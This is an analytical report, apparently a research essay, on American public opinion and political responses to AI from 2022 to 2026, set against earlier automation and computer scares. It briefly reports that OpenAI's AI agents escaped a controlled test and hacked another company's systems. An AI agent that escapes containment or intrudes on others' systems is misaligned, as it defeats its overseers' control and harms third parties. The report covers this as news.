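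The laws restricting comic books are harder to explain, because there was no concrete grievance in the sense used here. Orben writes that the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's 1954 book was instrumental in passing them, although the harm it described, a rise in juvenile delinquency, had many other possible causes. Legislators did have an industry they could regulate, which may matter more than being able to prove an injury. If so, laws against the more speculative risks of AI would be easier to pass than the computer record alone suggests, because a few well-known companies build the most advanced systems.

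Evidence from several periods suggests that governments prefer mild first steps. Congress responded to the automation scare with hearings, retraining and a commission, and Britain responded to the microchip alarm with study groups, subsidies and training. Orben would also expect this, since commissioning research lets politicians respond without choosing a remedy. California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed to avoid a ballot measure, is an exception.

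Voluntary pledges have the least precedent in the history of computers. The closest parallel is from comic books, whose publishers adopted their own code in 1954 while Congress was investigating them. Commissions and pledges are also easy to arrange, and governments start with them on many subjects unrelated to technology. If governments start with them on AI, as forecast, that would therefore be only weak evidence that reactions to AI are following those to earlier computers. Several governments starting with strict laws would be strong evidence against this.

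## Public opinion on AI, 2022–2026, against the earlier patterns

Polls of Americans through the end of 2026 provide evidence on the first four of the six predictions, and two have clear results. People fear for jobs in general more than for their own, as predicted, but approval of AI has not risen with use. The predictions about human-like minds and fading attention can't yet be scored under their rules. The evidence so far suggests that a sizeable minority credits AI with a mind, and that attention to AI has grown since 2022.

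### Minds in chatbots

Five months before ChatGPT appeared, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, was sentient. He was impressed by how it discussed emotions and self-awareness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. In 1966, some users of ELIZA, a far simpler program, had reacted much as the engineer did.

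Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 3,500 Americans in three waves between 2021 and 2023. One in five said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, according to BroBible, and 30% thought there were already AIs that could perform any task a human can. No AI could do that at the time. Anthis blames technology companies for overselling their products, as the US Navy did with the perceptron in 1958.

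In Canada in 1971, too, more people overrated what computers could do than thought computers had human-like minds. But the Canadian and American questions can't be compared to tell whether belief in machine minds has grown, because the Canadian one was about thinking and the American one was about feeling. People can easily believe that a program thinks without believing that it feels.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers that asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median researcher gave 1%. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much larger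 numbers. With an average of 16%, at most a third of the public can have answered 50% or more. The result is therefore compatible with one in five Americans believing that some AI is already sentient, but also with far fewer.

Some studies report much higher figures because they count almost anyone who doesn't rule out AI consciousness as believing in it. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) asked 123 people to rate the likelihood that AI could experience consciousness from 1 to 5. Only 11 chose 1, "completely unlikely", and the study treated the other 112 as thinking that AI could be conscious in some way, although someone who answers 2 probably thinks it unlikely. By the same rule, everyone in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues who gave a chance above 0% would count as a believer.

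People may also talk to a chatbot as if it had a mind without believing it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically studied what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious. Many users do not regard AI as a complete human mind. In a poll of 1,604 Americans in early summer 2026, three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

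In 1963, Robert Lee found that people in direct contact with computers were the least in awe of them. The pattern seems different for AI. A study summarised in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* found that Americans who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to chatbots. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an app that offers a simulated friend or partner. Replika's users rated their chatbot more than one standard deviation higher on both sentience and mind. But people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to choose Replika.

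If using chatbots leads people to see minds in them, such beliefs should become more common. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the research, reports that people are increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to current technology, though they still attribute much less to AI than to living things.

Lee's question about whether machines can be smarter than people has become a poor test of overattribution. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 Americans to compare AI with people. On factual questions, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, the figures were 33% and 28%. By then the best models did better than most people on many tests of both, so the respondents who thought AI was worse may have been the mistaken ones.

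The prediction about human-like minds fails if the share of believers is below 10% in most probability samples. The Sentience Institute's figure is twice that threshold, and its sample was nationally representative. Such a sample resembles the population but isn't necessarily drawn at random, and nonrandom samples can greatly overstate how common rare beliefs are, as the online poll about the Holocaust did. The prediction can't be scored until several surveys of random samples include a yes-or-no question about current AI.

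### Jobs in general and one's own job

The best evidence on fear for jobs comes from a pair of questions asked twice, a year apart. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults, 800 of whom had jobs, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked everyone whether AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, and workers whether they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Two other surveys allow a similar comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of interviews with about 1,300 adults, mostly the same people each time. Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed 3,297 adults by post in autumn 2017.

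| Survey | Jobs in general | Own job |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern and Gallup, autumn 2017 | 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates | 23% of workers worried about losing theirs to AI |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 56% expected fewer job opportunities | 21% of workers concerned that theirs might become obsolete |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% expected fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers concerned that theirs might become obsolete |
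| Annenberg, 2026 | 58% expected a negative effect on employment | 41% of people in work worried about losing their job or some hours |

In every row, the general figure is more than 10 points higher than the personal figure. Annenberg's personal figure is the highest, partly because its question included shorter hours. Among employed people aged 30 to 49, Annenberg's personal figure was 48%.

But a survey that asked about harm of any kind fell just short of the threshold. In February 2026, 40% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI would have a negative effect on society, and 31% that it would have one on them personally, a gap of 9 points (Futurism, 2026). This survey is also the clearest test, because the questions about jobs compare what people expect for others with how worried they are for themselves. People can reasonably expect to keep their own jobs in a shrinking market,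 but it is harder to imagine escaping an effect on the whole of society. Most of the surveys met the threshold, so the prediction held, but more clearly for jobs than for harm in general.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the gap between the general expectation and personal fear widened from 35 points to 40. But personal fear grew faster in proportion, by 43% compared with 25% for the general expectation, so it is unclear whether people are starting to see themselves as potential victims.

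Fear for one's own job was no higher in April 2025 than in 2017, even though ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and rose only in the following year. A separate Gallup series on whether workers think technology might make their jobs obsolete shows an earlier rise, from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. Marketplace's *Thanks to AI, more U.S. workers worry that technology threatens their jobs* reports that the series had been fairly flat since 2017. Its 2017 figure must therefore have been well below the 23% in that year's postal survey. The difference in wording apparently affected the results as much as ChatGPT's first year did.

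Nearly all of the rise in the Gallup series came from college graduates. In 2017, workers without a degree were almost twice as worried as graduates. By 2026, graduates were both the most regular users of AI tools and the most worried about their jobs, according to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, which reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. In the 1950s and 1960s, factory workers, dockworkers and miners had the most to fear from automation.

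More people may now expect job losses in general, but this is less certain. In 2017, 73% expected a net loss, slightly more than the 71% who told Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14% did. The Heldrich Center (2024) provides a better comparison because it used the same wording twice. In August 2018, 53% of workers agreed that new technologies eliminate more jobs than they create, and in November 2023, 63% did.

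In a 1965 Louis Harris poll, 8% felt threatened by automation at work, according to Marist Poll. That poll is too different from the March 2026 one for a firm comparison. If feeling "threatened" is about as strong as being "very concerned", the matching 2026 figure is 10% of workers, little changed from 1965. If it is only as strong as being "somewhat concerned", the figure is 30%, almost four times as high. The 1965 poll may also have included people who did not work, which would make the share of workers who felt threatened higher than 8%.

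### Growing use and falling approval

Futurism reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Quinnipiac found that the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in a year. If approval rose with use, enthusiasm should have grown too. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's yearly figures for how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life, most recently from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

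| Year | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

In 2021 there were about two concerned people for every excited one, and by 2026 there were nearly six. Because Pew described AI differently in 2021, the safest comparison is between recent years. From 2024 to 2026 chatbot use grew by 16 points, while the excited share fell from 11% to 9%. The prediction was to count as failed if use grew by at least 10 points without any growth in favourable views, so it failed. The record from 1987 to 2015 was also evidence against it.

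Quinnipiac also found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. In the March 2026 poll, only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before. In an NBC News survey of registered voters, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The only topics less popular than AI in that survey were the Democratic Party and Iran, according to Smith (2026) in *Poll*.

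Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The overall level has been flat since then, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults had been the most hopeful group in Pew's 2021 survey, as they were in Texas in 1984 and in the 2015 national poll. Most of them have experience with AI through chatbots.

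Within any single survey, though, users are still calmer than non-users. Annenberg divided people by how often they had used AI in the past month and asked about its effect on the United States over the next ten years:

| June–July 2026 | Positive effect on the US | Negative effect on the US | Negative effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI | 9% | 54% | 58% |
| Used it once to a few times | 14% | 40% | 59% |
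| Used it many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% | 57% |

Suppose using AI causes this whole difference, and people who already like AI are no more likely to try it. Turning 16% of the public from non-users into light users would then raise the positive share by 16% of 5 points, or 0.8 points. Even if all of them became heavy users, the share would rise by only 3.2 points. A few months of bad news could easily cancel that gain. Heavy users are also just as pessimistic about jobs as people who never use AI, so experience does not seem to relieve the most common worry about AI.

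Knowing more about AI does not reliably reassure people. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. They also surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, and found that the experts expected less risk and more benefit. But the experts chose to work on AI, so their knowledge may not explain the difference.

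A 2015 poll that found lower approval is weak evidence against the later fall, because its question differed from the one Quinnipiac asked in March 2026. In 2015, 11% of Americans expected AI to do society more good than harm, but 43% chose "equal amounts". Quinnipiac offered no middle option and asked about daily life instead of society, and 34% expected more good than harm.

People may also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 which technology came to mind first, 29% said chatbots, the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Hardly anyone in 1987 or 2015 can have been thinking of a chatbot they used themselves.

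In 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Brauner and colleagues describe an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, which found mostly worry in developed countries and more enthusiasm in developing ones. Among the richer countries, South Korea stood out because its respondents emphasised how useful AI could be. These differences make it hard to attribute American pessimism to human nature, as one might from general models of hype and panic. Britain seems closer to the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry there after the warnings of September 2026.

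### Attention from 2023 to the autumn of 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this outcome that year. The large rise in concern in Pew's surveys came at about the same time, but ChatGPT was also new, so the yearly surveys can't separate the effect of the statement from the effect of ChatGPT.

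In 2025 much of the discussion among investors and technology writers turned to disappointment. Many users found OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, less impressive than they had expected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said investors were overexcited about AI. In Gartner's hype cycle, this would be the trough of disillusionment.

As in earlier cycles, this disappointment was mainly among people who had paid for the technology, and the wider public does not appear to have shared it. Pew measured concern at 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% thought it was developing more slowly. YouGov (2026) found in February that a majority thought companies were investing too much in AI, but people who fear AI could give that answer as readily as people who think it is a bubble.

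OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test during the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company's systems. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September. In it, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down was a good thing, while 13% thought it was a bad thing.

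Several other polls that month found widespread concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

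These figures show that concern was high in September, but few show how much it had risen. Pollsters often write new questions when a subject is in the news, so many of the September questions have no earlier results for comparison. Answers to the repeated questions changed little. Reuters found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, compared with 55% in March.

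Fear of extinction has grown over a longer period, but not equally across the political spectrum. By September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up 19 points from 2023, while conservatives were almost unchanged at 44%. In Monmouth University's 2015 poll, also a probability sample, 44% of all Americans were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. That question is similar enough to Quinnipiac's that a real increase is likely, although "concerned" is milder than "worried", which probably explains some of the 29-point difference.

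Opinion moved faster on data centres, a more concrete issue, than on AI in general. Between Annenberg's interviews in February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%. Opposition to local data centres was almost as high among heavy AI users (60%) as among people who never used AI (64%).

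None of these results measures how much people care about AI compared with other issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. A survey before the November elections that did compare issues found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The parties also gave voters little reason to choose between them on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

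The prediction that attention would fade within a few years fails if news coverage of AI and the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem are both higher in late 2026 than in 2023. The polls described here measure neither, so the prediction can't be tested yet. Awareness is the closest substitute. Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. Annenberg's figures suggest that attention was level or slightly lower by the summer, before the events of September revived it. The automation scare faded within about four years, whereas 69% of Americans were following the warnings about AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

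## Political responses to AI, 2023–2026, against the earlier patterns

Few Americans have any say in how companies build AI, but some can vote on the data centres where it runs. These are warehouses full of computers, and the largest ones built for AI use as much electricity as a city. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

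Voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 measures, Bonatesta reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 proposals in favour of data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

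*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 ballot measures, including seven moratoriums in Maine, where Bonatesta counts three. Opponents of data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. These towns were not a random sample, because someone had to care enough to put the question on the ballot. But in NBC's national exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, so many other towns would probably have voted the same way.

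Lundry's averages suggest that people object more to a data centre they can picture than to one they have to imagine:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
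| Planning rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| A financial guarantee from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

The rows describe different towns, so the comparison is rough. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters is better evidence because it covers data centres at three distances in one survey. Respondents split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People object most to the data centres closest to home, although they expect AI to hurt other people's jobs more than their own.

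Public opinion turned against data centres quickly in 2026. In January, 37% of respondents to a Politico poll said they would support a data centre within three miles of their home and 28% said they would oppose it. By July, 24% were in favour and 41% against, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a referendum against data centres that Katzenberger (2026) describes as the country's first (*Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Voters in Monterey Park, California, then banned data centres permanently, with 88% in favour (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In Independence, Missouri, voters removed three of the five council members who had approved a data centre in a 5–4 vote.

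It is less clear that these votes were about AI. In the TrueDot.ai survey that Lundry cites, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for that survey and would presumably prefer voters to be angry about bills rather than AI, but the Annenberg interviews support the result, since heavy users of AI opposed local data centres almost as much as people who never use it. Still, this was more than the usual resistance to construction. ITIF asked about several kinds of development in August, including housing, roads, solar farms and wind farms, and data centres were the only kind with more opponents than supporters.

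People who listened to voters during the campaign heard concerns vaguer than complaints about bills. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a discussion among political professionals a week after the election. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said people in his focus groups had called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance, much as critics of the National Data Center had in 1966. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and out of their control. A proposed data centre gave them something specific to vote against. The resulting bans restrict where companies can build, but would slow AI itself only if enough places passed them to make computing power scarce.

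### Schools and screenwriters

The two largest American school districts have restricted AI twice. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the next month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. In September 2026 both districts announced new moratoriums (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

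New York's moratorium covers pupils up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children or two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles applied its own to all students. Parents complained that schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology (Walker, 2026, *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*).

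The bans may not change much in classrooms. Days before term began, New York City had not said which tools its ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes switching off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and maybe impossible.

This sequence differs from the usual story of a panic that fades, because the alarm had died down by the summer of 2023 and returned about three years later. In Amy Orben's model, worry moves on to a newer technology, but here it returned to the same one after pupils had been using it for years. The chatbots of 2026 were much more capable than the first ChatGPT, so whether parents were worried about the same technology is partly a matter of definition.

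The Hollywood screenwriters' dispute was much more like those of the automation scare. About 11,500 writers went on strike in May 2023, mainly over pay from streaming but also over AI. They did not ask studios to stop using AI. The contract that ended the strike after 148 days lets writers use it if the studio agrees, but studios can't require them to or treat AI output as source material in order to pay them less. The Pacific longshoremen had bargained the same way in 1960, accepting machines in return for protection.

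Readers tended to blame the unions during the New York newspaper strike of 1963, but in August 2023 Gallup found that 72% of Americans sympathised more with the striking Hollywood writers and 19% more with the studios. This may be partly because viewers still had plenty of older programmes to watch, while the 1963 strike left readers without a newspaper.

### Pledges before restrictions

Prediction 6 was that governments would begin with commissions, training schemes and voluntary pledges. It would have failed if several major governments had imposed legal restrictions on AI developers before trying any of these, and that did not happen.

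In the United States, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in May 2023, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July. President Joe Biden did not order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government until October, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain hosted an international summit in November 2023 at which companies agreed to let governments test their models. The European Union appointed an expert group in 2018 and published voluntary guidelines in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. China also published principles in 2019 and introduced binding rules on generative AI in August 2023. Italy comes closest to an exception. Its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, but it used an existing privacy law.

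Pledges were still the preferred method in late 2026. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

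The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something similar between countries on 30 November. His "Manchester Compact" would commit governments to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

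Some mild first steps were followed by stricter ones. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model at the government's request. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. After the automation scare, by contrast, the government offered retraining and set up a commission but never restrained the companies that automated.

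### Laws against harms that had not happened

Prediction 5 was that opposition would become binding law only where people had a concrete grievance and could name an institution responsible for it. The data-centre bans fit well, and so do several laws that legislators passed themselves. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Teenagers whose classmates had made such images of them had campaigned for it. That October, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about killing themselves.

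But the prediction failed, because California and New York also passed laws against a harm that had not yet occurred. In September 2025 California required the developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

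It would be too generous to call the prediction a success, because advocacy groups organised for both the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 and the 2025 law, and organised opposition is part of what "backlash" means here. The 2025 law did draw on a report by academics whom the governor had asked for advice, which gives some support to the argument that these laws were a response to experts rather than to opposition.

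The laws against future harms required little of companies, which may explain why they passed. California's law mostly requires companies to publish their plans, which several leading developers already did. The vetoed bill would have held developers responsible for preventing serious harm. This contrast fits what the privacy laws suggested, that such laws pass when no powerful group stands to lose much. Legislators also knew whom to regulate, even though nobody had been injured, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

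Europe's AI Act combines both kinds of rule. It bans specific practices, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and regulates uses such as hiring and credit. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess dangers such as losing control of them. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The rules on hiring, credit and other high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. Rules on how AI is used affect thousands of ordinary businesses, which have more reason to object than a few developers asked to publish a safety plan.

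Data-centre bans passed even though they are costly to some very rich companies. Voters could impose many of them directly, without persuading a council or a legislature. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres. The threat of a ballot measure also led California to pass its 2018 privacy law. The condition about powerful opponents therefore seems to apply mainly to laws that must pass a legislature.

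The reasoning behind the prediction holds up best on jobs. Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment, yet at the post-election discussion Mamo said policymakers had no robust set of answers. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs, but acknowledged that it would be hard to tell when automation had caused a job loss, which was also difficult for the economists and officials of 1961.

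Congress might still pass a law aimed at the most advanced models. By 4 December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to a comparison by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

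### How quickly the laws came

Measured from the first widespread alarm, American legislators acted faster on AI than on automation or data banks:

| | Automation | Data banks | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1955 | 1966 | March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training large models |
| First official inquiry | October 1955, congressional hearings | June 1966, congressional hearings | May 2023, Senate hearing |
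| First binding national law | None; the training act of 1962 bound no employer | Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| Years from alarm to law | 7, to the training act | 4, or 8 to the Privacy Act | 2 |
| What the law covered | Courses and allowances for workers | Access to one's own credit file | Intimate images published without consent |

This comparison makes Congress look faster on AI than it has been. The Take It Down Act deals with only a small part of what people fear from AI. It also covers real photographs, so it would have been useful even without AI. A general law on AI developers would be a fairer comparison with the Privacy Act, and more than three and a half years after the open letter, Congress had not passed one. The Privacy Act took eight years, though, so it is too early to say that Congress has been slower on AI.

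The starting dates are also open to dispute. Norbert Wiener was warning of mass unemployment in 1950, so the count for automation could start five years earlier. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI in November 2016, and if the count for AI starts there, the first law took more than eight years instead of two. Deciding when alarm became "widespread" involves a lot of judgement, and with only three cases, a single choice can reverse their order.

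Years may not be the right unit for comparing the two responses. In 1966 most people met computers through a bill or a punched card, while about half of American adults were using chatbots little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The response to AI may have been slower relative to how far the technology had spread. The table also leaves out other countries. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, before any American national law, but the Commission had proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

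### AI in the elections of November 2026

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the midterm elections varied widely, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centres crucial. In the TrueDot survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue, which put them 14th of 15. In Buchanan's post-election poll, AI came last, at 1%.

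TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, just 33% said that data centres had influenced them. Many people will apparently say an issue had some influence if the question assumes that it did. The exit polls' majorities are therefore probably too high, and even 33% may be, since people are poor judges of what influenced them.

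Other issues mattered more. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% the cost of living, followed by the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main complaint about data centres is the price of electricity, so some anger about data centres may appear in the polls as anger about the cost of living. It also says that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. By November 2025 they were already a factor in several state elections, according to Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025).

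It is hard to show that data centres decided any race. Democrats who had promised to restrict them took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa (Levy, *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere, with a net gain of at least 262 state legislative seats, so many of these candidates might have won anyway. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in closely fought areas, but a climate campaign group publicised the poll (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

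Reason reports that Democrats whose advertising featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose advertising didn't, which is evidence against a large effect. Reason suggests that Democrats couldn't gain much by opposing data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. Campaigns may also have used the issue most in the districts hardest to win.

In the CBS exit poll, majorities in both parties opposed a data centre in their community: 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, along with 78% of independents. Most opponents voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but Republicans who opposed data centres still mostly voted Republican. The law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican places in the local votes. Inside Climate News reports in *Michigan Voters Just Sent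 a Resounding Message About Data Centers* that critics of data centres won in both parties' primaries there. Opposition to the National Data Center had also come from both parties. The main difference in 2026 was in national leadership, where Trump remained the industry's most prominent supporter.

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

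The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against regulation.

After the primaries, the AI groups largely avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election campaigns by late October. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's groups spent more than $4 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

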